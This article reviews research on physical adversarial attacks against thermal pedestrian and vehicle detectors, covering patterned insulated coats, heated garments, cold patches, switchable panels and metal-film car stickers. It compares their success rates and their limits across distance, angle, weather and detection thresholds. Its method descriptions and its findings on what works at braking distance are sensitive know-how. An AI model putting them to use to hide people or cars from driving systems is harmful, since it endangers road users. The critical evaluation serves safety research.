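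The clothing was less effective beyond about 7 metres and from the side, and its pattern transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors. The team later wrote that production had taken seven people 15 days and that the insulation on the outside looked strange.

Other groups' comparisons with this clothing can be misleading. Wei and colleagues found that the bulb and aerogel patterns lowered their detector's average precision by only 9.5 and 24.1 per cent, respectively. In Zhu's simulation, the aerogel pattern lowered average precision by 87.7 per cent. Wei's group used YOLOv5 instead of YOLOv3 and limited each rival design to a single patch, which removes the main advantage of a pattern meant to cover a whole garment.

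### Heated clothing and attacks without inside access

The Tsinghua group found a similar advantage for computed patterns when it used heat instead of insulation. In *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), electrically heated clothing with a computed pattern lowered the average precision of YOLOv3 by 43.95 per cent, compared with 19.21 per cent for clothing with randomly placed heaters.

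Zhu's group computed these patterns with full access to the target detectors. Other researchers have tried black-box attacks. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Infrared Blocks*, begin with random arrangements of hot and cold blocks and read the detector's score for each. They combine and alter the arrangements, keep a new one only if it scores no higher than the one it would replace, and repeat. The resulting blocks, worn on the front, back and sides, had success rates above 80 per cent at most of the distances and angles tested.

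In *Multi-View Black-Box Physical Attacks on Infrared Pedestrian Detectors Using Adversarial Infrared Grid* (2024), Tiliwalidi, Hu and Shi combined this kind of search with a pattern repeated around the clothing. They imitated folds with a thin plate spline, which moves a few points of an image and bends the rest smoothly between them. They report success rates of 80.00 per cent in simulation and 91.86 per cent with real clothing. Attacks usually work less well in physical tests than in simulation, so the higher physical figure may mean that the physical test was easier.

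Both searches still need the detector's confidence scores for many trial images, and an attacker is unlikely to get those from a car on the road. Li, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *AdvDisplay*, also object that warming and cooling pastes lose their temperature over time. They were proposing a rival device, but their objection has a sound physical basis.

### Modelling the body in three dimensions

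The 2022 design began as a flat pattern, so its simulation only roughly matched a garment on a moving body. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), Zhu, Huang and colleagues instead built digital models of a person and a coat and covered them with real thermal photographs. For the coat, they used photographs taken day and night, indoors and outdoors, because the same cloth looks different in each setting.

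The program places dark squares, representing insulation, on the digital coat. It then draws the wearer from a random direction and pastes the figure into a street scene. Because the drawing software is differentiable, the program can calculate how slightly moving or turning a square would change the detector's score, and adjust the squares to lower it.

The team targeted YOLOv9, a newer detector that they had fine-tuned on thermal street images. Its average precision for people in the test images was 0.95. In simulation, the computed pattern succeeded 86.38 per cent of the time, compared with 38.19 per cent for a random arrangement of the same number of squares and 4.65 per cent for ordinary clothing.

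For the physical test, the researchers recruited eight volunteers and recorded 100 videos, half of them indoors. The volunteers stood 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera and turned on the spot. Each repeated the same positions in ordinary clothing, a coat with a random pattern and the computed coat. The researchers took 6,000 images from the videos, 2,000 for each kind of clothing, and discarded detection boxes that scored below 0.7. With the computed coat, the success rate was 80.11 per cent indoors and 76.85 per cent outdoors.

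The table lists the physical tests by Zhu's group. The first three rows show the drop in average precision and the last two show the attack success rate, so only figures within a row are directly comparable.

| Test | Computed pattern | Random pattern | Blank board or full insulation | Ordinary clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board, 2021 | 34.48% | not tested | 14.91% | baseline |
| Aerogel clothing, 2022 | 64.6% | 28.3% | 22.8% | 4.0% |
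| Heated clothing, 2023 | 43.95% | 19.21% | not reported | not reported |
| Three-dimensional design, indoors, 2026 | 80.11% | 26.53% | not tested | 7.12% |
| Three-dimensional design, outdoors, 2026 | 76.85% | 23.03% | not tested | 8.38% |

The computed pattern had more than twice the effect of its controls in every row, which is good evidence that the computation matters. The exact percentages are less certain because successive images of one person turning on the spot are very similar, so 6,000 images provide much less evidence than 6,000 independent trials would. Eight volunteers also represent only a small part of the variety of human bodies.

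The 2026 study also did not test a fully insulated coat. In simulation, adding squares beyond the best number reduced the success rate from 86.38 to 83.73 per cent, which the researchers consider consistent with the weak effect of full insulation in 2022. But the fall is small, and even the coat with the most squares had a pattern, so the direct comparison between a patterned garment and a fully insulated one still comes from the 2022 experiment.

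The 80.11 per cent figure also depends on the 0.7 threshold, and a carmaker might choose a different one. In simulation, the computed pattern clearly outperformed random patterns and ordinary clothing at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9.

To test transfer, the team ran images of the coat through detectors for which it had not computed the pattern. It also made a second coat, for which it had minimised the combined scores of YOLOv9, Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR. These are the success rates of the two real coats against six other detectors:

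| Detector | Pattern computed on YOLOv9 alone | Pattern computed on three detectors |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 46.29% | 65.16% |
| YOLOv8 | 50.11% | 68.33% |
| YOLOv11 | 41.91% | 62.55% |
| Mask R-CNN | 39.22% | 68.04% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 31.06% | 59.73% |
| DINO | 18.55% | 57.29% |

The first coat did best against other versions of YOLO and worst against DINO, a transformer-based detector, where its success rate was 18.55 per cent. The comparison does not show how often DINO missed people in ordinary clothing, so it is unclear how much of that rate is due to the pattern. The second coat did better against all six detectors, with an average success rate of about 64 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for the first.

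These six detectors weren't used to compute the pattern, but they are similar to the three that were. Mask R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN are closely related to Faster R-CNN, and DINO builds on the same family of designs as Deformable DETR. A carmaker's detector could differ more in its structure and training images. The results make transfer to such a detector plausible, but they don't show how often it would happen.

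### Distance, movement and weather

Distance is the clearest limit. When volunteers faced the camera, the 2026 coat's success rate stayed above 78 per cent from 3 to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. As the wearer moves away, each warm or cool area covers fewer pixels. Once an area is smaller than a pixel, the camera averages it with its neighbours and the pattern blurs into an even grey. At that distance the coat works only as partial insulation, and the 2022 controls suggest that insulation alone has a fairly weak effect.

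The distance at which a pattern works depends on the camera. HOTCOLD Block succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at 1 and 2 metres, but only about 34 per cent at the longer distances tested, up to 4 metres. Wei and colleagues used a phone attachment with 160 × 120 pixels, too few to show the shape of the blocks properly. If resolution were the only limit, doubling the number of pixels across the same field of view would double the distance at which a pattern works. A sharper camera shows the detector both ordinary pedestrians and adversarial patterns more clearly.

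The researchers also designed these patterns for people at close range. The bulb and HOTCOLD simulations used only people more than 120 pixels tall. The camera that took those images had 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, so an adult 1.75 metres tall would reach that height at a distance of about

773 × 1.75 / 120 ≈ 11 metres

where 773 is the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. At 39 metres, roughly the distance a car needs to stop from 45 miles an hour on a dry road, the same adult would be only 35 pixels tall. For the 2026 coat, the simulated camera stood just 2.5 to 5 metres away. The failure beyond 8 metres may therefore come partly from how the team computed the pattern, and it would be unwise to treat 8 metres as a permanent limit. Researchers have already studied attacks on visible-light pedestrian detectors over a much fuller range of distances.

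Viewing angle now limits these attacks less than it did. The success rate of the insulating patches fell from 94.67 per cent directly in front to 83.38 per cent at 30 degrees. The 2026 coat's success rate stayed above 77 per cent from every angle at 5 metres, although it was lower from the side, where there is less room for the pattern. Pedestrians crossing the road are often side-on to the driver, so the results from the front probably overstate the danger in that situation.

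Body movement weakens the coat's effect most when it hides the pattern. Standing volunteers went undetected 81.06 per cent of the time with their arms at their sides, 73.22 per cent with their arms spread, and 60.79 per cent with their arms crossed over the chest. Sitting lowered the rate in every arm position, perhaps because the digital model was standing. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that the coat works much less well when something covers a large part of it, as a bag or parked car could on a street.

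In the conditions tested, the success rate varied little with weather or location. It was 78.08 per cent in sunshine, 75.83 per cent under cloud and 74.58 per cent in fog, and between 75 and 78 per cent on a city road, a hillside and a riverside. The tests did not include rain or snow, which could wet the cloth and change its surface temperature.

Hot weather is a more basic problem for insulated clothing. In a simple model, the contrast between the insulated areas and the rest of the coat is proportional to the difference between skin and air temperature. If skin is at 34 °C, warming the air from 10 °C to 30 °C reduces that difference from 24 degrees to 4, so the pattern would lose five-sixths of its contrast. Zhu and colleagues note that the pattern becomes unclear above about 30 °C. The coat should therefore work best on cold nights, when thermal cameras are otherwise especially good at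 finding pedestrians.

None of these garment tests put the camera on a moving car. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), a review that also covers clothing designed to fool visible cameras, describes five stages of testing: simulation, short-range physical trials, changes of distance and camera, tracking over time, and combined visible and thermal sensing. Most studies cover only the early stages. The 2026 coat reached the third, with tests at several distances and with two camera models, but its success rate was measured on single images. Even indoors, YOLOv9 found the wearer in about one image in five, and software that follows a person from frame to frame could use those detections.

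## Patterns that keep working when the person or the background changes

Researchers have computed many thermal patterns for a single photograph, pedestrian or kind of scene, and such a pattern might stop working when someone else wears it or the wearer turns a corner. Newer tests show that one pattern can work on many people. Some patterns work almost as well in a different kind of scene, but others lose two-thirds of their effectiveness. None of the main attack studies has tested the same pattern in different seasons.

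### How the background affects a fixed pattern

A thermal detector needs a temperature difference between an object and its background (*Contrast-Guided Cross-Modal Distillation for Thermal Object Detection*, 2025), and the background's temperature varies with place, hour and weather. *T-CLIP* (2026), which trains a model on thermal images and captions, lists some regularities. Open sky is among the darkest parts of an image, roads are brighter, and people and vehicles are usually brighter still. Roads look bright by day and intermediate at night. Evaporating water cools plants, so they look darker than buildings. Fog and rain reduce contrast across the whole image.

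The background changes where a patterned coat's edges appear in a thermal image. Suppose a thermal camera measures 24 °C on the outside of a coat and 14 °C on its insulated squares. In front of a road at 13 °C, the squares almost merge with the road, and the detector receives a figure with pieces missing. In front of a sun-warmed wall at 24 °C, the rest of the coat merges with the wall and the squares stand out as separate dark blocks.

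The rest of the scene can also weaken the contrast within the pattern. If a camera spreads a scene of 0 to 40 °C evenly over 256 shades of grey, the ten degrees between coat and squares take up 64 shades. A cold sky and hot asphalt might widen the range to 80 degrees, reducing that to 32. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, a patch with black areas succeeded 82.44 per cent of the time, but the rate fell to 34.78 per cent when those areas were a mid-grey close to their surroundings.

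Chen and colleagues argue that the shapes in the background also matter. Foliage is full of fine edges, which activate a network's early layers, while buildings have parallel lines and right angles, which activate the deeper ones. A pattern that disrupts detection among leaves may therefore be much less effective among buildings. The explanation is plausible, but their field and city scenes probably also differed in temperature, so the tests cannot separate the two causes.

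Sometimes the background hides a person who isn't wearing an adversarial pattern. *WiSARD* (2023), an image dataset for wilderness search and rescue, includes people on a rocky shore whom a thermal detector missed completely because their temperature was too close to that of their surroundings. A visible-light detector found them with high confidence. A fair test of a pattern therefore needs a person in ordinary clothing at the same place and time for comparison.

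### One pattern for many people

*Thermal Topology Collapse*, from March 2026, describes a universal pattern of cold, curved blocks. Particle swarm optimisation sets which blocks to include and how far their edges bend, within limits that stop neighbouring blocks from overlapping. It starts with a group of candidate patterns and repeatedly moves each one towards its own best version so far and the best found by the whole group. The method needs only the detector's confidence scores. It rates each candidate by the detector's average confidence across all the pedestrians in a set of images, after random distortions that imitate folds, movement and camera noise.

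In 2021 Zhu and colleagues already wanted their bulb board to achieve "a universal attack on different people", and they optimised it over a whole set of pedestrians, as the newer work does. The newer paper therefore overstates its novelty when it presents its attack as the first universal physical attack on thermal pedestrian detectors and classes the bulb board as a design for single cases. It is more valuable for the breadth of its simulations, which covered nine detectors and five sets of thermal images.

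In the first simulations, the researchers computed a separate pattern for each detector and each set of images. The success rates, averaged over the nine detectors, ranged from 52.59 to 77.90 per cent. These results show that one pattern can hide many people in similar scenes. To test whether a pattern also works in different scenes, they computed patterns on one set of street images from the camera maker FLIR and applied them unchanged to the other four sets. The right-hand column below shows the results, averaged over the nine detectors.

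| Test images | Pattern computed on these images | Pattern computed on the original FLIR images |
|---|---|---|
| Newer FLIR set, different sensor | 63.4% | 57.5% |
| LLVIP, night scenes | 72.1% | 65.9% |
| MFNet, complex backgrounds | 77.9% | 75.2% |
| M3FD, varied weather | 52.6% | 46.3% |

Patterns moved to new scenes succeeded, on average, only about 3 to 6 percentage points less often than patterns computed for those scenes. This probably understates the loss, because the search did not always find a good pattern for the new images. Against the detector YOLOX on the night scenes, for example, the transferred pattern succeeded 94.29 per cent of the time and the one computed for those scenes only 53.47 per cent. Even so, the patterns did not depend on the particular streets in the FLIR images.

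The choice of detector made a much larger difference. On the original FLIR images, patterns computed for Faster R-CNN succeeded 89.91 per cent of the time, while patterns computed for the transformer-based DETR succeeded 20.20 per cent of the time. A pattern computed on YOLOv3 hid 60.20 per cent of pedestrians from Faster R-CNN but only 14.30 per cent from DETR.

The researchers tested the pattern physically by making it into wearable cold patches and taking 232 images at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres. The patches succeeded against YOLOv3 92.59 per cent of the time. The success rate was 100 per cent up to 6 metres and 85.29 per cent at 8.4 metres. In simulation, the pattern's success rate against the same detector was only 62.42 per cent, so the physical test was almost certainly easier. The physical test also did not include a random arrangement of patches for comparison. The researchers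 reported its results by distance but not by wearer or background, so the evidence that the pattern is universal comes almost entirely from simulation.

A pattern computed from a single image can also work on other people. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection*, Yong, Wang and colleagues (2026) computed the outline of one heat-blocking patch from one image, with random changes of size and added noise. They tested it outdoors, mostly at 20 metres. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, the patch succeeded 98 per cent of the time when the wearer changed clothes and 96 per cent when the wearer stood still at night. The rate was 74 per cent when the wearer moved and 44 per cent when the camera moved, as it usually does on a road.

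The same patch weakens the earlier finding that thermal patterns fail beyond about 8 metres. As a person walked towards the camera, Yong and colleagues recorded these success rates:

| Distance | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 to 45 metres | 100% | 92% | 10% |
| 25 to 35 metres | 88% | 60% | 11% |
| 15 to 25 metres | 31% | 16% | 4% |

The patch worked best at 35 to 45 metres. The stopping distance from 45 miles an hour on a dry road is about 39 metres, which falls within that range. Yong and colleagues suggest that the patch loses its effect close up because the detector receives more detail of the body. The figures do not include how often the detector missed the same walker without a patch, although in other trials it consistently found an unpatched person standing beside the wearer.

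A lower detection threshold would defeat much of this attack but produce more false detections. Yong and colleagues report that lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.4 weakens some earlier patches even more, cutting their success rate from over 90 per cent to below 20.

### Patterns that can change

Two groups have built devices that can display a new pattern when the old one stops working. AdvDisplay, which Li and colleagues presented in 2025, is a hand-held panel of elements that warm or cool depending on the direction of an electric current. A controller uses sensor readings to hold each element at a chosen temperature between 20 and 50 °C, so the user can change the pattern without rebuilding the panel.

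Heat leaks between neighbouring elements and blurs the pattern, so the researchers made their program avoid large temperature differences between them and limit the power the panel would need. These limits reduced the simulated success rate from 59.6 to 48.2 per cent. A random pattern on the same panel reached 29.6 per cent.

In physical tests, the panel succeeded 96.1 per cent of the time at 2 metres but only about 42 per cent at 5 metres, where the low-resolution camera blurred it. Moving outdoors lowered the rate by 12.1 per cent. Li and colleagues used a model to estimate that the panel needs about 196 watts, enough to drain two to four typical laptop batteries in an hour. The tests demonstrate precise temperature control, but the team did not report resetting the panel for a new scene, and the ability to do that would be the main reason to build one.

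Chen and colleagues tested patterns for different backgrounds with AdvDyn, which uses a panel whose emissivity changes under a small voltage. They computed the patterns to make the detection network's internal response to a person resemble its response to the background. They first tested fixed patches with a general pattern, a pattern for fields and a pattern for cities, then displayed field and city patterns on the panel.

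| Patch and pattern | Success in a field | Success in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, general | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Fixed, for fields | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Fixed, for cities | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Switchable panel, for fields | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Switchable panel, for cities | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 76.55 per cent for fixed patches and up to 91.55 per cent with switching. The 76.55 per cent is the general patch's average across field, city and indoor settings, and its indoor rate was 94.45 per cent. The 91.55 per cent does not appear in the detailed results, where the closest figure is 91.18 per cent, for a fixed patch made for fields.

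The switchable panel averaged 69.3 per cent across field and city when it showed the right pattern in each place, barely more than the fixed general patch's 67.6 per cent. Choosing the right fixed patch for each place would have raised the average to 85.8 per cent. The panel probably fell short because its pattern was coarser and its two states differed by only 2 to 3 °C in apparent temperature.

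A fixed pattern can still work in a city. Zhu and colleagues' 2026 coat succeeded about as often on a city road as on a hillside, which they attribute partly to the varied street scenes in their simulation. The coat also carries its pattern on all sides, and its testers discarded detections scoring below 0.7, whereas Chen and colleagues used a stricter limit of 0.3 in their physical tests. That difference in thresholds alone could explain much of the gap between the two sets of results.

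A military university designed AdvDyn for battlefield use, but its results have some bearing on road traffic because the team computed the patterns on street images of pedestrians and tested them on common detectors. Switching between patterns mainly helps a military target that has to cross both open country and towns. Someone trying to deceive a car could choose the street in advance, so the fixed city patch, at 80.43 per cent, is a better guide to the danger than the switchable panel. However, AdvDyn breaks down results by distance for its fixed patches only from 2 to 8 metres, and it describes the switchable panel's results beyond 15 metres only as consistent. The fixed city patch's success at braking distance is therefore unknown.

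Switching would also be harder on the road than in a simple choice between field and city, because the background depends on where the camera is. As a car approaches, the area behind a pedestrian may change from a parked van to a wall and then to open road within a few seconds, and the background is different again from a car coming the other way. The wearer would need to know what lay behind them from each car's position. AdvDyn cannot sense this, and its developers list automatic sensing of the surroundings as future work.

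### A change of season

The FLIR street images used for the 2026 coat, the universal cold patches and AdvDyn were taken in Santa Barbara, California, between November and May, so they cover neither summer nor a harsh winter. Thermal contrast varies strongly with the season, so *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) spread its 11,196 images for use at road junctions almost evenly over the year. The thermal detection contest in ChaLearn's *Track description* uses the coldest day in its data as the starting point for training because objects' relative thermal appearance varies least in the cold.

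Devices with a fixed temperature range may behave differently in winter and summer. The universal cold patches stay at about 24 °C, so they would look warm on a freezing night, when the outside of a coat can be much colder. This might weaken the attack only somewhat, because in simulation white (warm) blocks still succeeded 51.59 per cent of the time, compared with 62.42 per cent for black (cold) ones. In milder weather, when the clothing is also near 24 °C, the blocks could almost disappear. AdvDisplay cannot go below 20 °C, and its power demand grows with the temperature difference between it and the air. Holding an element at 35 °C would take more than twice as much power in air at 0 °C as at 20 °C.

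Zhu and colleagues tested their coat over only five hours, during which its success rate fell from 83.17 to 77.83 per cent. Much longer recordings of ordinary scenes exist. In *Seasons in Drift*, Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues created a long-term set of thermal images to study how detectors cope with changing conditions. A successor, *LTDv2* (2025), has more than a million frames from nine months, with the temperature, humidity and sunshine for each clip. Researchers could paste one pattern into these images and track its success from month to month. They would also have to adjust the pattern's own temperature to the weather, which would require measurements from real garments worn outdoors throughout the year.

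## Stickers that hide a real car

A pedestrian's body heat changes little over a day, but a car looks different in a thermal image before, during and after a drive. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026), a study of finding vehicles from the air, names engines, exhausts and sun-heated surfaces as sources of a vehicle's heat pattern. These warm up and cool down separately. A car parked in the sun all morning has a hot roof and a cool exhaust, while a car just driven on a cold night has a cool roof and a hot exhaust. A sticker pattern computed for one state may not work in the other.

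A car also has a large surface, and traffic approaches it from every side. A saloon seen from behind is slightly wider than it is tall, but from the side it is about three times as long as it is tall. A detector has learned to recognise both shapes and those in between, so a pattern has to disrupt all of them. A car is easier to hide than a person in one respect, because its panels are rigid and the pattern doesn't fold or stretch.

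### Tests on model cars

The first thermal attacks on vehicles avoided most of these difficulties. *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, which dealt mainly with pedestrians, included a video of a vehicle with an insulating patch. The detector missed the vehicle in 696 of 750 frames (92.8 per cent). *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) tested a patch meant to fool both visible and thermal detectors. It succeeded in 96.5 per cent of frames at 1 metre and 83.5 per cent at 5 metres. With the camera 30 degrees to either side, the rate was about 81 per cent.

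According to Zhu and colleagues, the vehicles in both studies were model cars. A model has no engine, and its materials differ from those of a real car. Distances aren't comparable either. For example, a 1:24 scale model 5 metres from the camera appears the same size as a real car 120 metres away.

Hu and Shi (2023), in *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors*, report 100 per cent success against a thermal vehicle detector from five directions within 30 degrees of the front. They trained the detector only on vehicles at least 300 pixels wide. The training camera had a 45-degree field of view, so a car seen from behind is that wide only within about 5 metres. In simulation they compared their patch with two rival attacks but not with a random shape, so it is hard to tell how much optimising the shape contributed.

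### A shadow on a digital car

In *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers*, Zhu and colleagues tried to hide a real car from every side and from any height between ground level and directly overhead. They chose a Mercedes-Benz A200L because a member of the team owned one.

They started with an ordinary digital model of the car's body, made of many small flat faces, and unfolded it onto a plane like a cardboard box. They then took thermal photographs of the real car with its engine running, cut them up and laid the pieces on the matching faces. When the program folded the model up again, it showed the car's heat pattern from any direction. Zhu and colleagues used a similar method for their 2026 coat, but they took photographs at different times and places, so their model covered more conditions.

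The next step was to find shapes for the stickers. A search that can darken any point on an object tends to produce scattered dark specks that nobody could cut out accurately. In *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, an unrestricted search hid every pedestrian in simulation, and forcing the specks into a compact patch lowered the success rate to 93.6 per cent.

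Zhu and colleagues got compact shapes by using the shadow of a digital solid as the outline of a sticker. Their program casts the shadow onto a plane, fills the outline with the grey that metal film has in a thermal image and lays it on the digital car. It then calculates how to deform the solid, change the angle of the shadow or move the shadow across the car to make the detector less confident. The shadow of a single solid is always in one piece, so the program needs no extra rule to stop the sticker from breaking up.

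Left to itself, the search would give the solid many small spikes, and the shadow would have a ragged edge. The program therefore minimises a sum:

L = s + w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + w₃L₃ + w₄L₄

The term s is the detector's confidence that it has found an object. The four other terms penalise sharp angles between neighbouring faces of the solid, long edges, departures from a sphere and general unevenness. Each w is the weight of one penalty. The first penalty is the average of 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the directions two neighbouring faces point in. The value of 1 − cos θ is 0 where the surface is flat and 1 where two faces meet at a right angle.

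The team argues that a solid gives the search more possibilities than a flat outline. To test this, it applied the methods from the two model-car studies to its own digital car. These methods hid the car from the detector Faster R-CNN in 14.97 and 20.06 per cent of views, about as often as random shapes did (18.26 per cent). But they compute a pattern for a single image, and the test covered views from all around the car. That difference may explain their poor results better than the lack of a solid does. A flat outline optimised over the same range of views would have made a fairer comparison.

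The finished stickers are thin metal film, which looks dark on a warm car because of its low emissivity.

### Results in simulation and on real cars

In the physical tests, the researchers compared the computed stickers with randomly cut stickers and no stickers. They first used three identical 1:24 scale model cars, heated with hot water, and then two real cars, one black and one white. They tested each real car under all three conditions in turn and took 3,688 images from 30 videos of these cars. The table shows the share of images in which Faster R-CNN missed the car.

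| Test | Computed stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.31% | 18.26% | 2.10% |
| Model cars | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |
| Real cars, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

This is stronger evidence than any of the clothing studies provides. With the engine running, the computed stickers hid the real cars nearly 15 times as often as the random stickers did. On the 2026 coat, the computed pattern succeeded only about three times as often as the random one. A likely reason is that random stickers leave most of a large car unchanged, while squares on a coat cover much of the wearer's torso wherever they are placed.

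The model cars were poor substitutes for real ones. The detector missed a plain model car 19.08 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model didn't look much like a car. The computed stickers beat the random ones by 49 percentage points on the models and by 85 on the real cars. High success rates from the earlier model-car tests are therefore hard to interpret without a control. Full-size tests are still unusual enough that *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?* (Di, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is entirely about camouflage covering one real vehicle.

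The number of images makes the real-car test look larger than it was. Thirty videos of about two minutes each come to an hour of film, so the researchers took roughly one image a second, and neighbouring images must have been very similar. Both cars were the model the team had computed the stickers for. The team says its method would work for any car, but it didn't try these stickers on another model.

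In simulation, the researchers also tested the stickers on six detectors that they hadn't used to compute them:

| Detector | Computed stickers | Random stickers | No stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.80% | 45.81% | 15.27% |
| RetinaNet | 86.83% | 17.07% | 4.49% |
| YOLOv3 | 86.52% | 50.00% | 25.15% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.83% | 23.65% | 12.28% |
| Libra R-CNN | 79.04% | 28.74% | 16.47% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 73.35% | 23.95% | 18.86% |

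The computed stickers did best against every detector, but their advantage over random stickers varied. Random stickers hid the car from YOLOv3 half the time and computed ones 86.52 per cent of the time, so the computation added only about 37 points. It added 60 points against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector, which is notable because patterns for clothing have usually transferred badly to transformers.

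The paper's abstract gives the range of 73.35 to 95.80 per cent directly after the result for real cars, so a reader could mistake it for another real-car result. The team tested its real-car images only on Faster R-CNN, the detector whose inner workings it had used to compute the stickers, so transfer to other detectors remains untested on real cars.

The six detectors also date from 2016 to 2021, and newer ones may be harder to fool. Chen and colleagues found that their emissivity patch for people succeeded 81.18 per cent of the time against YOLOv5 but only 23.95 per cent against YOLOv8. Huang and colleagues tested vehicle patches on detectors other than those used to compute them. The patches succeeded 49.4 to 62.7 per cent of the time on four older detectors and 36.3 to 40.6 per cent on YOLOv11. A carmaker that updates its detector may unintentionally weaken an existing pattern, but an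 attacker with access to the new detector could compute another. In simulation, the five standard defences that Zhu and colleagues tried did little to stop the stickers.

### From the car park to the road

Zhu and colleagues present the real-car test as an assessment of safety in real autonomous driving scenes. They used a camera on a tripod to film parked cars in open and underground car parks on a sunny day of about 25 °C. Some of these choices probably favoured the stickers, and the effects of others are harder to predict.

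Distance matters most, because the simulation covered only 1 to 8 metres. Under the earlier braking assumptions for a dry road, a car can stop within 8 metres only from about 28 km/h or less, so this range represents parking and slow traffic. A faster car would need to detect the obstacle from much farther away, where the stickers might not hide it.

In the kind of camera that took the training images, the rear of a car is about 174 pixels wide at 8 metres and 36 pixels wide at 39 metres. The stickers would have much less distinct outlines at the smaller size, but they are larger than the squares on a coat and should remain visible from further away. Greater distance also doesn't always weaken an attack. The heat-blocking patch that Yong and colleagues tested on a pedestrian worked best at 35 to 45 metres. Testing the same car stickers at 10, 20 and 40 metres would require little more than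 a longer car park and would show how distance affects them.

**Viewing height** affects the simulated result more than the real one. The simulation weighted 16 vertical angles equally, from horizontal to straight down. A camera in another car 8 metres away looks from only about 4 degrees above the horizontal, so at most about two of the 16 angles resemble its view. The simulated success rate of 96.31 per cent is mostly an average over views that a drone might have. In the real test, the camera was 1 to 2 metres above the ground, a realistic height for a road vehicle, and the stickers still succeeded 91.49 per cent of the time.

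The simulated success rate also fell at 2 metres and at horizontal angles of 0 and 180 degrees. If 0 degrees is the front of the car, as is common in such models, the stickers were weakest when viewed from oncoming and following traffic. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the detector may be more robust there because of its training images. A public set of street scenes naturally contains many cars seen from the front and behind.

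**The confidence threshold** was 0.6, so the researchers counted a car as hidden even if the detector found it with a score of 0.55. Lowering the threshold would recover some of these cars, but how many depends on how far the stickers lowered the scores. The success rate of *CDUPatch*, a coloured pattern for vehicles, against YOLOv5 fell only from 75.6 per cent at a threshold of 0.7 to 64.0 per cent at 0.3. Yong and colleagues' patch lost most of its effect when they lowered the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1. The researchers reported results for the stickers only at 0.6, so a lower threshold could reduce their effect a little or a lot.

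The researchers also required a box to overlap the true one by at least 0.5, so they would have counted a car as missed if the detector drew a confident box around only its front 45 per cent. This threshold is sensible for scoring a detector, but a vehicle is just as safe if it brakes in response to a partial box. Stickers that visually divide a car could well produce such boxes, and the success rate would then overstate the danger.

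**Temperature and weather** determine how dark the stickers look. With an emissivity of 0.8 for the car's surface and 0.1 for the film, the difference in their apparent temperatures is roughly

0.7 × (T − T_env)

where T is the temperature of the panel and T_env that of whatever the film reflects. A bonnet at 45 °C in a garage at 25 °C gives a difference of 14 degrees, and a door at 28 °C gives only 2. A running engine and sunshine on the bodywork therefore help the attack.

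Switching the engine off for an hour lowered the success rate by only 3 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues think the pattern became less distinct as the cars cooled. The drop could have come from chance differences between videos, since the 30 videos covered three kinds of sticker and two engine states, or about five videos per combination. An hour is also a short time for a car to cool on a warm, sunny day. A car left overnight under low cloud would be a harder test, because it would be almost as cold as its surroundings.

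Rain could be an even bigger problem for the attacker. Water has a high emissivity, and a thin layer blocks long-wave infrared, so a wet sticker should look much like the wet paint beside it. Dirt and frost would have a similar effect. The sunny-day test didn't cover any of these conditions or an outdoor scene at night, when a thermal camera is most useful to a vehicle.

**Movement** was missing as well. On the road, the air flowing past a car cools its panels, while its tyres and brakes heat up and give the detector more to recognise. The camera's own movement may also blur the edges of the stickers in the image. A moving camera more than halved the success rate of Yong and colleagues' pedestrian patch. Stickers on a rigid car might lose less of their effect than a patch on a walking person, but a detector on a moving vehicle also gets many chances to find the car.

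The result is most relevant to a stationary car at close range on a dry day. A plausible case on a real road would be a broken-down car with its engine still warm, if the stickers also worked from farther away.

### Later patterns for vehicles

No one appears to have independently repeated the real-car test. The closest physical successor is *CDUPatch*, which uses a patch whose colours warm unevenly in sunlight. *CDUPatch* tested three versions on real cars, filmed by drones carrying visible and thermal cameras. All three worked from every side, two of them from 10 metres away and the third from 20, up to a limit of 90 or 100 metres.

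This is a much longer range than in the sticker study, but the patch faced upwards, towards the drone, and a camera in another car would see it almost edge-on. The results give the limits within which the patch worked, not a success rate for each distance, so they can't be compared with the 91.49 per cent for the stickers. Single-colour boards hid vehicles from the thermal detector at most 10.9 per cent of the time, while the computed pattern hid them 75.6 per cent of the time. The choice of colours clearly mattered, although a random mixture of the same colours would have been a stricter control.

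Huang and colleagues returned to emissivity in 2026 with *MEC-Patch*. Their program designs a patch made of materials with different colours and emissivities, intended to defeat visible and thermal detectors at once. It tries many combinations, keeps the better ones and recombines them, giving extra weight to scenes in which the detector still finds the vehicle. One of the researchers works at Raytron, which supplies the thermal camera in DiDi's robotaxi.

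Huang and colleagues tested the patch only on existing images and in simulation. It succeeded 53.5 to 59.0 per cent of the time against five detectors, across a mix of scenes including snow, desert and a city at night. Random patches succeeded at most 1.4 per cent of the time. The researchers credit the steady results partly to emissivity, which stays nearly constant when the weather changes.

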